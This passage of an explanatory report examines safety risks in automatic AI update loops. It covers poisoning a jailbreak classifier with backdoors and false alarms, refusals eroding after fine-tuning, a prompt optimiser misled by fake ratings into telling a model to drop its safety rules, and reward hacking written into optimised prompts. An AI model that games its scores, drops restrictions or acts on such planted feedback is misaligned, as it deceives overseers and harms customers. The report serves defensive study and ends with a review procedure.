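If *R* submissions produce *S* samples, each submission accounts for *S*/*R* of them on average, so this multiplication is greatest when the operator has the fewest submissions. With one example and 1,000 variants, as in the tests by Peng and colleagues, a single tampered submission could shape everything the classifier learns about that kind of attack. An operator who retrains within an hour of seeing a new jailbreak is close to that position. Waiting for 50 independent examples reduces the influence of each to 2%.

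Huang and colleagues used the poisoned samples to produce two kinds of error, one of which was false alarms, where the classifier blocks harmless messages. At a 1% poisoning rate, they could cause false alarms on messages with a particular format, subject or name without affecting most others.

| Harmless content the attacker targeted | False alarms on that content | False alarms on similar content |
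|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0 to 29% for the same questions in other formats |
| Questions about professional law | 98% | 8 to 28% for international law |
| Messages mentioning ChatGPT | 95% | Below 12% for messages mentioning Claude or Gemini |

A classifier that the researchers retrained without poison raised almost no false alarms on the formats and subjects they tested.

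The poisoned data also made the classifier miss attacks by planting a backdoor. The classifier missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger. Jailbreaks were harder to hide, and with one short trigger the classifier missed between 0% and 66% of them, depending on the kind. But some of the missed jailbreaks were of kinds it had just been trained to catch, so an operator could believe an attack was fixed while the attacker went on using it.

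These classifiers would probably have passed an ordinary accuracy test, since Huang and colleagues trained each one until it recognised at least 90% of the held-out attacks of every kind.

The experiment used a reconstruction of the method, and nobody has shown the same attack on a company's live classifier. The eighteen submissions made up 6% of the 300 jailbreaks of that kind, so an attacker would need many more to reach the same share at an operator that receives thousands. The attack also relied heavily on the injection. Without it, the researchers' attempts to cause false alarms about a named product succeeded only 6 to 9.5% of the time. The backdoor depended less on the injection, since it also worked when they put the poisoned samples directly into the training set. It worked on a much smaller classifier too.

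### Why false alarms lead to weaker protection

False alarms are a less obvious danger than missed attacks, but they can lead staff to weaken the classifier themselves.

An attacker can weaken a classifier by making it block so many harmless messages that staff loosen it, even if the classifier never learns to miss an attack. A classifier usually gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose the shop's classifier blocks attempts to obtain other customers' details, and an attacker poisons it so that it also blocks nearly every message about gift cards. Customers complain, and staff raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Some of the gift-card messages now get through, but so does a real attack that scores 0.7. If staff instead exempt messages about gift cards, attackers can bypass the classifier by mentioning a gift card.

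Operators tolerate very few false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier classifier system refused only 0.38% of production traffic, yet this and a 23% increase in compute limited its use. If 2% of the shop's messages concern gift cards, blocking them all would add about five times as many refusals as that system made.

Over-blocking leads companies to narrow their filters even without an attacker. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update two months later that cut these cases by about 85%. The company spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what to block, consulting experts, retraining the classifier, and checking that it still caught harmful requests. A small team with angry customers might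 narrow its filter in an afternoon and skip those checks.

Staff may also fail to suspect poisoning, because retraining on clean data causes false alarms too. In Anthropic's test of rapid retraining, the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. When false alarms jump after an update, the shop should read the new training samples before changing the threshold. If it finds harmless questions about gift cards labeled "harmful", it should go back to the previous classifier.

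An attacker's only aim can also be to block legitimate requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already shown that attackers could use false alarms to deny service to legitimate users, including by poisoning the fine-tuning data. With the name-based version, a company could make an assistant refuse to discuss a competitor's product. Such a narrow attack is harder to notice than a general failure because the total number of refusals hardly changes.

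Retraining can also weaken a classifier by accident. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that training one shared model on a new threat can make it worse at detecting older ones, so each update needs testing on both old and new attacks.

### Which defences worked

In one of two defences that Huang and colleagues tested, a language model checked each submitted jailbreak for injected instructions before any variants were written. It missed 10.3% of the tampered submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker who wants 18 tampered submissions to get through needs to send about 175, which is much harder if the operator caps submissions per source. But the model missed 24.1% of submissions that used the hardest version of the attack to detect, so about 75 of those would be enough.

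The inspector was also supposed to cut out the injected text so that the operator could still use the rest. In 35% of the cases it caught, it deleted the entire submission, and in 56% it left fragments of the injection behind. Discarding a flagged submission is safer, but the discarded text may contain a new jailbreak that works, so someone then has to write a clean example of that jailbreak for the classifier to learn from.

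The other defence replaced the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. False alarms on professional law questions fell from 98% to 0%. This is the best result in the paper, but it covers only one target and injections written in advance. Other researchers have since broken SecAlign with attacks designed to get around it, and Huang and colleagues expect a determined attacker to do the same here. The result also covers only false alarms, so it is unclear how well this defence would stop a backdoor.

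Adding harmless conversations to the training set looks less promising. The researchers caused false alarms on everyday messages even though half of the training set was harmless messages from the same collection. They suggest that harmless data would have to outnumber the poisoned data by orders of magnitude, which could slow each update.

They also discuss filtering the generated samples before training but did not test it. Deciding what a proper sample looks like is difficult, because a strict filter would remove the unusual variants that make the method useful.

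### Automatic updates or a short review

A person could also review the generated samples, which may be easier than designing a filter. The reviewer would check whether each sample contains an attack like the reported one. They would easily see that a law exam question doesn't, and they wouldn't follow instructions injected into a sample.

A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each sample would need more than eight hours to read all 3,000 generated samples, but only 50 minutes to read a random 300. If 60 of the 3,000 are poisoned, the reviewer is almost certain to see at least one and will see six on average. If the inspector has stopped all but two of the tampered submissions, only about seven poisoned samples remain, and the chance of seeing at least one falls to about half. Seven poisoned samples may have very little effect on the classifier, but no experiment has established how few are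 harmless.

The review need not add much delay, since Anthropic needed one to two hours to evaluate a new classifier and someone can read samples while that runs. The main difficulty is having a qualified person available at night and on weekends, which is realistic for a large AI company but not for the shop. Some jailbreaks also encode their requests, so the reviewer needs a decoded copy and may need more than ten seconds.

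If updates are fully automatic, anyone who can get a tampered submission past the inspector could poison the classifier. The poisoned version could be live within hours, before anyone has read the samples. Having a person review the samples first leaves the known jailbreak working until the review is finished, which could mean all night if nobody is on duty. The reviewer may also miss well-disguised samples.

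Whether a new jailbreak needs review before it is used for retraining can depend on where it came from. Jailbreaks found by the operator's own testers or automated attacker can be added automatically if they contain no text copied from outsiders. Those from public reports, bounty programmes or live traffic should wait for a review. A two-week holding period, which may suit customer ratings, would be too slow for blocking new attacks.

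The response can also depend on a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale that rates a cybersecurity jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. Minor jailbreaks can wait until morning. For a severe one, the operator can block the reported wording at once with a text-matching rule and retrain the classifier after the review. In tests by Peng and colleagues, rules of this kind cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold after one example of each kind of jailbreak, though they did worse on altered versions. Attackers could still use those versions until the retrained classifier was ready. However, staff can read a short rule in full before it goes live, which they can't do with 3,000 training samples.

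## Preventing retraining from weakening a model's refusals

The main model refuses many harmful requests without help from a classifier. Retraining can weaken these refusals even if every conversation in the training set is honest and harmless.

### Why harmless examples have this effect

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write the replies in its training set. It changes the weights θ by an amount Δθ chosen to minimise

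−Σ log p(replyᵢ | promptᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where the sum runs over the training examples. If all 2,000 of the shop's examples show the assistant completing a task, nothing in the sum depends on how the model answers a request for malware. Training can change that answer at no penalty. Selecting by ratings, as the shop does, makes such a one-sided set likely.

The examples also push the model toward complying, because almost every reply in them begins by helping. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites research that attributes the fragility of refusals to safety training that mainly affects the first few words of a reply. If the model becomes less likely to open with "I can't help with that", it loses most of its tendency to refuse.

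Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the effect widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then sent each model 330 harmful requests. The share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless collection, did slightly less damage. Malware and fraud were consistently among the worst affected categories, so an average over all categories can hide a bad result in one of them.

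Later experiments found the same thing with narrower data. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, produced an attack success rate of 66.0%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in succession, in all six orders. Both models became more likely to carry out harmful requests, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. A retraining loop is also a long succession of tasks, so a good result after one round doesn't guarantee a good result after the next.

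### Models that train on their own tasks

Shao and colleagues tested systems that generate their own training material. In one of them, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and tries to solve them, and a Python program checks the answers. They compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this self-training. The comparison used HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, which are collections of harmful requests; RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malware; and MATH500, a test of mathematical ability.

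| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | Correct answers, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested | 64.8% → 74.4% |
| 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested | 66.2% → 76.2% |
| Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% | 54.0% → 72.6% |
| Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% | 54.8% → 78.6% |

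HarmBench has only 400 requests, so the smallest drop on it, 18 answers, could be partly due to chance. But every model also got worse on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the self-training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, which is the pattern that comparison with a fixed baseline is meant to catch.

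The problems the models had invented contained nothing harmful. To see whether the training method mattered, the researchers collected the correct solutions and fine-tuned the original Coder 7B to imitate them. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. This is a single preliminary comparison, but it should concern the shop, which also trains its model to imitate successful replies.

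Two agents showed similar losses. AgentGen trains a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on planning tasks generated by a language model. The model's safe rate on a 2,000-case agent test fell, though Shao and colleagues show this only in a chart. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. The share of 140 risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. That share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites, but fell on tasks involving captchas (tests meant to keep bots out).

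Part of SEAgent's increase may just reflect greater competence, since an agent that has learned to use more programs will also complete more harmful tasks. But the agent had also stopped refusing. After training, it began inserting a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers, a task it had declined before training.

The main weakness of the Absolute-Zero results is that they came from small models with little safety training, which already gave unsafe answers to around a third of the HarmBench requests. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started from three safety-trained models that refused 96 to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training with either of two methods, the models refused only about 70 to 75%. So a high initial refusal rate did not prevent the loss, at least in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Nobody has published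 the same measurement for a current frontier model.

However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve reasoning while preserving or even strengthening refusals. Its theoretical analysis covers training that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which may partly explain why its findings differ from the others. Absolute-Zero's training also used checkable answers, so checkable rewards alone are evidently not enough to preserve refusals.

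### Losses that refusal tests can miss

A support assistant sees addresses, orders and complaints, and must judge which details belong in which message. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning on harmless data can damage this judgement while leaving refusals almost unchanged.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 3,000 real customer-support conversations. On 493 scenarios in which an agent must decide whether to share sensitive information, the models' scores then fell by 17.1% and 18.9% relative to their original values. Scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%, so a company that tested only refusals would have missed the decline and released both models.

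In a controlled experiment, Goel and colleagues wrote two sets of replies to the same 3,000 office requests. Both sets solved the tasks equally well, but in one the assistant looked through the user's emails and files without asking, and in the other it asked first. Training on the first set cut privacy scores by 70.2% on average, and training on the second cut them by less than 1.5%. The larger drop seems to occur because the models learn that they may use any information they can reach. When a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had to write to a team leader asking for a different project, it mentioned the user's trouble with a professional licence, which the original model had left out.

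The shop should worry about this because customers probably give their best ratings to an assistant that anticipates their needs. After a few months of training on those ratings, the assistant might tell a courier why a customer returned their last order.

Training on GSM8K's maths problems had almost no effect on privacy, but it badly weakened Llama-2's refusals in *Unforgotten Safety*. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Goel and colleagues studied only imitation training, so it's unclear whether reinforcement learning on live ratings has the same effect.

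Emergent misalignment is a broader failure, in which training on narrow data, such as insecure code or incorrect advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained narrowly on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts outside those subjects. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It also cites a study in which three mitigations reduced the effect, but particular triggers still produced it. The cause remains in dispute, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. For the shop, this is probably a smaller risk than ordinary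 refusal loss, as long as its checks keep wrong answers out of the training set.

### Mixing in safety examples

One way to preserve refusals is to add examples of correct refusals to each training set. This only partly worked when Qi and colleagues tried it with the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, and with 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%.

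Newer tests show much larger effects, but at a price. Precise rankings across experiments mean little, because measured safety is very sensitive to small choices in how researchers test it, as *GradShield* (2026) notes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give the most useful comparison, since they tested two protections on the same models with the same 500 extra examples. In 350 of these the model refuses a harmful request, and in 150 it helps with a harmless request that looks harmful. They mixed all 500 into each set of 5,000 task examples and minimised

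L = L(task) + β · L(imitate) + α · L(match)

The second term rewards the model for writing the supplied replies, and the third rewards it for matching the original model's word-by-word scores. Setting α or β to zero switches off one of the protections.

With imitation alone, Mistral-7B's attack success rate ended 51.1 points below the original model's. But its refusal rate on harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones was 53.4 points higher. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a gate based only on those scores would have missed the over-refusal.

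A fall of 51.1 points is possible only if the original Mistral carried out more than half of the harmful requests. The safety examples therefore taught it many new refusals as well as preserving old ones. An operator whose model already refuses well has less to gain from them.

At the same proportion, the shop would add 200 examples to its 2,000 conversations. The examples should come in pairs on either side of a rule, such as a $140 refund request that goes to staff and a $90 one that the assistant pays. If the set contains only requests that go to staff, the assistant may start sending every refund request to them. Someone has to write these examples and update them whenever the policy changes.

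Mixing in cautious examples helps privacy less. When Goel and colleagues replaced half of the over-eager office replies with cautious ones, GPT-4o-mini's loss of privacy protection shrank from 98.1% to 65%. In a separate test on conversations about emotional situations, removing the 10% of examples that most strongly pushed the model away from protecting privacy reduced the loss from 24.3% to 14.9%.

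### Limiting how far the model moves

The matching term in the formula above uses the same 500 requests as the safety examples, but only to keep the model's output close to what the original would have produced. On Mistral, this left the attack success rate 5.4 points below the original model's and raised over-refusal by 5.1 points. That is a much better trade-off for an operator who is content with the original model. But the matching term will also preserve the original's faults, and the original Mistral carried out a great many harmful requests.

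The matching method gives better results when the starting model is safer. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2 complied with almost no harmful requests before fine-tuning. In *Unforgotten Safety*, the matching method kept the attack success rate against Llama-2 below 2% after training on maths, code or sentiment data, and reduced task performance by less than 2 points. Another method in the same tests was even safer but lost 8.1 points on the sentiment task.

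How much repeated retraining weakens refusals depends on which model serves as the original. Suppose each monthly retraining loses 2 points of refusals relative to the model it has to match. The shop could lose 24 points in a year if it always matches last month's version, but the loss should stay near 2 if it keeps matching the same original. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the untouched original throughout their sequences.

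Operators can also limit changes to the weights directly, but they have to choose the right weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tested a standard method that slows changes to weights important for earlier tasks. With this method, attacks on Llama-3.1 succeeded 40.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% without any protection. Leaving out the training examples that would have changed the weights most worked better, reducing the attack success rate on HarmBench by a factor of 5.6 compared with no protection.

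Liu and colleagues used a more targeted method. With interpretability tools, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, they found the 1 to 2% of features that drive refusals, then penalised any change in them during self-training. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks as much as unprotected ones. A reward model that penalised unsafe answers protected refusals less and slowed the improvement.

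However, the method may make a model refuse too many harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report keeping over-refusal "below 18%" on ordinary harmless requests, but a support assistant that refused close to that share would be of little use. They also give two different values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, so an operator would need to tune it from scratch. The method also requires interpretability tools already fitted to the model, which most operators don't have.

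*RefusalGuard* (2026) also protects the internal patterns behind refusals. It reports that models fine-tuned on GSM8K with its method were much safer than those fine-tuned the ordinary way, and their maths scores were competitive. Staff still shouldn't treat an intact pattern as proof of safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that imitation training moved Mistral's "refusal direction" further than matching did, yet the model gave fewer harmful answers.

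Gentler training takes the least effort of the measures in this group. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates (bigger changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally did more harm. But not every operator can adjust these settings. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let the researchers choose only the number of passes over the data. Matching is impossible on any service that accepts only example conversations, and a shop that rents its model this way can change only the training set.

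### Repeating safety training afterwards

Another option is to let the loop train freely and repair the damage at the end. Shao and colleagues took the 7B Absolute-Zero model, whose safe rate had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. This raised the safe rate to 62.75%, recovering 13 of the 18 safe answers that had been lost. They did not report how many harmless requests the repaired model refused.

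That omission matters because safety training on its own can make a model refuse far too many harmless prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on difficult jailbreaks refused 74–84% of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks and about a third of plain harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless examples lowered these rates to 30–51% and 14–17%, but raised the attack success rate by 3–5 points.

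Repair has the advantage of coming last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite a two-stage experiment in which safety suffered more when task training followed safety training than when it came first. But the next retraining will start to weaken the refusals again, so the shop would have to repeat the repair every month, and a loop that releases every five hours would have to include a repair in every release.

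### Leaving the weights alone

An operator can avoid this kind of damage by putting new lessons in the prompt rather than retraining on them. Goel and colleagues placed between 32 and 256 examples of over-eager assistance in a model's prompt, without changing its weights, and found no statistically significant loss of privacy. Text in the context can still do harm. A coding agent lost almost half its refusals when Shao and colleagues gave it stored strategies. But an operator can get the original model back by deleting that text.

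The drawbacks are that the model has to read the extra text at every request, which takes computing time, and that some skills are hard to convey in a prompt. The Coder 7B model's gain of nearly 19 points on MATH500 came from changing its weights. But the shop's assistant can already look up orders and pay refunds, so most of its failures probably come from gaps in its instructions, such as a new return policy that nobody added. Staff can fix those with a few sentences, and they can read every word of the change before it affects customers.

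## Reviewing automatic prompt repairs

Staff can read a prompt edit and undo it in seconds, but only if they know about it. A loop that writes, tests and installs its own edits can remove a restriction before anyone reviews the edit. In November 2025, OpenAI published the complete code of such a loop in *Self-Evolving Agents*, so an auditor can trace where the loop could remove a restriction.

### A loop that rewrites its own prompt

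The agent in OpenAI's example summarises sections of a drug company's regulatory documents. Its two-sentence starting prompt simply asks for a summary. The agent writes one summary per section, and four graders score it between 0 and 1.

| Grader | What it checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | How many of the section's chemical names appear exactly in the summary | 0.80 |
| Length | How close the summary is to 100 words | 0.85 |
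| Similarity | How closely the summary's text matches the section's | 0.85 |
| Model judge | Whether the important technical facts survive | 0.85 |

The summary passes the gate if at least 75% of the graders pass it, or if its average score is at least 0.85. If it fails both tests, the loop collects feedback from the graders that failed it, such as a note that a chemical name is missing, and sends it to a prompt optimiser with the old prompt, the section and the summary. The optimiser writes a new prompt and the agent tries again, up to three attempts per section. OpenAI describes the result as a "self-healing workflow".

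In the published log, the original prompt averaged 0.805 on the first section and failed. The second version averaged 0.720 and also failed. The third averaged 0.762, still lower than the original, but passed because three of the four graders accepted it. The gate's approval was based on one summary.

An instruction can easily disappear in this process. The optimiser receives feedback only from graders that failed, so it can't tell which lines of the old prompt the other graders' passes depend on. It also rewrites the whole prompt each time instead of changing a line. By the fifth rewrite, the two sentences had become several lists of rules under headings, including a rule that the summariser must not "paraphrase, summarize, interpret". The optimiser's standing instructions probably contributed, since they require a more specific prompt, without paraphrase or omission, at every rewrite. The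 gate passed the fifth rewrite on three sections in a row.

The loop tests each rewrite on the section that caused the failure and doesn't retest earlier sections. OpenAI acknowledges that this risks fitting the prompt to the latest complaint and making it worse for everything else. If the shop copied the design, it would test a repair for a late-delivery complaint on that one conversation, where the refund limit never comes up.

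### How a zero for safety can pass

With four graders, the 75% rule lets a summary pass even if it scores zero on any one of them. The lowest average that can pass is (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.85 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. A summary could leave out every chemical name in the section and still be accepted if it passed the other three graders.

Suppose the shop builds a similar gate with six quality graders, for things like accuracy and tone, and one safety grader that gives 0 when the assistant breaks the refund rule. A candidate then gets 1.0 from all six quality graders and 0 from the safety grader.

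- Share of graders passed: 6 / 7 = 86%, and the gate needs 75%.
- Average score: (6 × 1.0 + 0) / 7 = 0.857, and the gate needs 0.85.

The candidate passes both tests, although passing either would have been enough. Raising the threshold only postpones the problem, because each quality grader the shop adds reduces the safety grader's weight in the average. With *n* graders, one zero and the rest perfect, the average is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so a candidate that scores zero on safety can meet a threshold of 0.90 once the shop has ten graders.

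Averaging can also hide a violation inside the safety score. Only 20 of the shop's 1,000 test conversations involve a refund above $100, so a candidate that breaks the rule in all 20 still follows the policy in 98% of the test conversations. It would pass a safety grader with a pass mark of 0.95.

A single overall score is an unreliable measure even of ordinary quality. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, compared their automatic evaluator with human reviewers on 100 support chats. The evaluator agreed with the reviewers 87% of the time when it scored several qualities separately, but only 67% of the time when it gave a single overall score.

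### When every attempt fails

OpenAI's loop rewrites the prompt each time a section fails. After the third failure, it carries the newly rewritten prompt forward, even though no grader has scored it. OpenAI feeds the loop a fixed dataset to imitate a stream of live requests. With a real stream, the next customer's conversation would be the first test of that prompt.

At the end of a run, the code restores the most recent prompt that passed. If none ever passed, it keeps the last ungraded rewrite. According to the accompanying explanation, the loop instead picks the prompt with the highest total score, but the code prints that prompt's details without installing it. Someone who audited the explanation without reading the code would approve a safeguard that the code doesn't implement.

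The function for going back to an earlier version deletes every later version from the record. If staff return from version 5 to version 2, versions 3 to 5 are lost, and the next rewrite becomes a new version 3. If an investigator later finds "version 3" attached to a bad refund, the number could refer to either of two prompts, and the text of the first no longer exists. The published loop never calls this function, but an operator would probably use it in an emergency, when investigators would need the deleted versions as evidence.

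OpenAI calls the example simplified and says that a real system needs guardrails that alert a person when triggered, and human approval of new prompts. In OpenAI's overview, the loop also alerts engineers when it runs out of attempts, but the sample code only prints a message and continues.

A later part of the same notebook uses a stricter loop, which tries each rewrite with two models and adopts it only if every grader passes. Otherwise, the loop keeps the old prompt. In the log, two candidates had average scores of 0.35 and 0.47, and the loop rejected both.

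This fixes the main fault but leaves a gap. The code also saves any candidate that met the looser 75% rule, and at the end of the run it installs the most recently saved one. A rewrite that the strict test rejected can therefore still be installed, unless a later pass overwrites it. The log also contains an evaluation that ran past its time limit and then counted as a pass. Its scores may have arrived just after the last check. But the gate calculates its percentage only from the scores it has received, so a grader that returned nothing would not count against the candidate.

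This matters little in a tutorial about summaries, but sample code is meant to be copied, and it would matter if a team copied the code into a system that can spend money.

### How feedback can turn an optimiser against refusals

In the examples so far, the scores could be trusted. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested what happens when the requests or the scores are bad. They used GPT-4.1 to answer requests and, through an optimiser called TextGrad, to rewrite the prompt. The optimiser started from a one-line prompt asking for a helpful assistant and rewrote it 50 times, each time based on ten scored answers. They used 100 requests from HarmBench for optimising and another 300 to measure the attack success rate.

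| What the optimiser worked from | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, with answers scored for helpfulness | −2 points |
| Harmful requests, with answers scored for correctness | +18 points |
| A corrupted score that rewarded harmful answers | +48 points |
| Helpfulness scores, with fake ratings inside the requests | +23 points |
| The same fake ratings, with the untrusted text marked | +7 points |

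Harmful requests alone did no damage when the score measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimiser added an instruction to refuse such requests, although nobody had instructed it to consider safety. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness score also rewards harmlessness, so they tried scores that separate the two. Scoring correctness raised the attack success rate by 18 points, and using a helpfulness score from another model raised it by 16. Nobody had tampered with the scores in those runs, so an operator could choose a correctness score for good reasons and still get a prompt that discourages refusals.

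Corrupting the score did the most damage. The optimiser still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but it pursued the corrupted scores and eventually told the model to ignore its safety rules. A different optimiser gave nearly the same result (+45 points). GPT-5.1 was safer at the start, complying with about 1% of harmful requests, but its rate still rose by 24 points. An operator that buys scores from an outside service is exposed to this attack if someone compromises the service.

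An attacker can fake ratings without access to the scores, by writing text inside a request that imitates feedback. The optimiser then treats it as real feedback. Combining fake ratings with a correctness score raised the attack success rate by 48 points, as much as corrupting the score directly. The defence marks where each request begins and ends, so that the optimiser can distinguish a customer's words from the system's ratings. It added almost no overhead and cut the rise from 23 points to 7. The optimiser's template in OpenAI's loop lacks this protection and pastes the source text under a plain heading without labelling it as untrusted. That was harmless with a drug document, but the shop would be pasting in customers' messages, which could contain fake ratings.

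These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary business. The measure is the highest attack success rate across the 50 steps minus the starting rate, so a rate that went from 7% to 30% and then down to 9% would still count as +23 points. Zhao and colleagues reasonably chose this measure because a loop might stop at any step, but an operator who tests each candidate prompt wouldn't have to accept the worst one. In the run with fake ratings, attack success rose at only 44% of steps and fell or stayed level at the rest.

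All the training requests in the table were also harmful, which would not be true of any shop's traffic. When only 10% came from HarmBench and the rest from a mostly harmless collection, the attack success rate rose by 10 points with fake ratings. There was no run on the same mixture without fake ratings, so it is unclear how much of the rise they caused. Part of it may have occurred because the mixture contained fewer harmful requests, which made the optimiser less likely to add refusals. The shop's traffic would make it even less likely to add them.

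Each experiment also ran only once. A difference of two points on 300 requests is six answers and could easily be chance, but a difference of 48 points could not. The safest conclusion is that whoever controls the scores, or can imitate them, has far more influence over the prompt than someone who only sends bad requests.

The real helpfulness score averaged 0.57 during the attack with fake ratings, slightly below the 0.61 without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that operators could watch for such a dip, but it might be too small to notice in the 10% mixture, where the average was 0.60. They also propose using several independent scores and investigating when the scores disagree, but they didn't test this.

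### What a reviewer can and can't see in a prompt

Bad feedback can spoil both retraining and prompt optimisation, but prompt optimisation leaves the damage in sentences that people can read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, argue that this makes prompt optimisation easier to supervise. They studied reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

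The optimiser, GEPA, keeps a pool of prompts. It picks one, runs a model with that prompt on ten tasks, and shows the answers and scores to a stronger model, which writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same ten tasks, GEPA tests it on 50 others and adds it to the pool. The experiments used three types of task with deliberately flawed scoring.

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint.
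- In conversations about delusional ideas, the score rewarded agreeing with users who trusted AI and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to build a chain of words and list possible faults in it, but the grader read that list and marked the chain down for any fault the model admitted.

Prompts that caused frequent hacking usually contained explicit instructions for it, such as to sort users by how trusting they were. When the researchers instead trained models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, the models also hacked, but they mentioned it less often in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

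A reviewer who finds a bad instruction can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model instead of a human reviewer, giving it a description of the hack and having it remove anything likely to cause it. In the word puzzle, the share of answers with concealed faults fell from 47% to 25%, and the score for the researchers' actual goal rose from 0.39 to 0.49. The edited prompts kept the useful advice the optimiser had found.

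The reviewer did much worse at reducing hidden faults when it received only a general definition of cheating. The rate of hiding faults then fell from 47% to just 43%. The reviewer left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique" because it hadn't been told that every user had asked for a critique. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Similarly, a reviewer at the shop who has never read the refund policy won't know about the limit, so a line that tells the assistant to settle refunds quickly will look like good service.

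Even with the well-informed reviewer, a quarter of the puzzle answers still hid their faults. Some of the prompt lines that remained worked indirectly. In the conversations about delusions, advice to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" was enough to make the model support users' false beliefs. In the multiple-choice test, describing the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice such lines because they look odd or unnecessary. That seems plausible for these examples, but they didn't test it with human reviewers.

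Most of the experiments also told the optimiser to look for hacks, which makes the resulting prompts more explicit. Without that instruction, only one run on the word puzzle produced frequent hacking. An automatic monitor then found the hack in the prompts 32% of the time, compared with 93% for prompts written with the instruction. That was still higher than the 1% for models trained with reinforcement learning, but a reviewer of an ordinary loop shouldn't expect the prompt to state the hack openly.

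The study covers bad instructions that an optimiser adds. A removed restriction is harder to spot, because even a careful reviewer who reads only the new prompt won't see that a line from the previous version is gone.

For the same reason, automatic shortening risks deleting restrictions. Biddulph and Carroll found that they could usually cut optimised prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score, which makes the prompts much quicker to review. The method removes instructions that don't raise the score. The shop's refund limit lowers the score, so it would be among the first lines removed. The shop can use shortening on general advice but should not use it on the rules.

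Retraining with reinforcement learning outperformed every prompt on two of the three tasks, although it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model.

### A procedure for reviewing edits

The faults in these loops suggest a procedure that a small team could follow.

1. Lock the restrictions. Keep them in a separate file that the optimiser can read but can't change, and have ordinary code insert that file into every prompt. The optimiser needs to read the rules so that it can avoid contradicting them.
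2. Limit the size of each edit. Ask for changes to a few lines, with a reason for each, and reject complete rewrites.
3. Compare the candidate line by line with the last approved prompt. Read the deletions and rewordings before the additions, and keep the written policy open beside them.
4. Test every restriction, with cases on both sides of its boundary.
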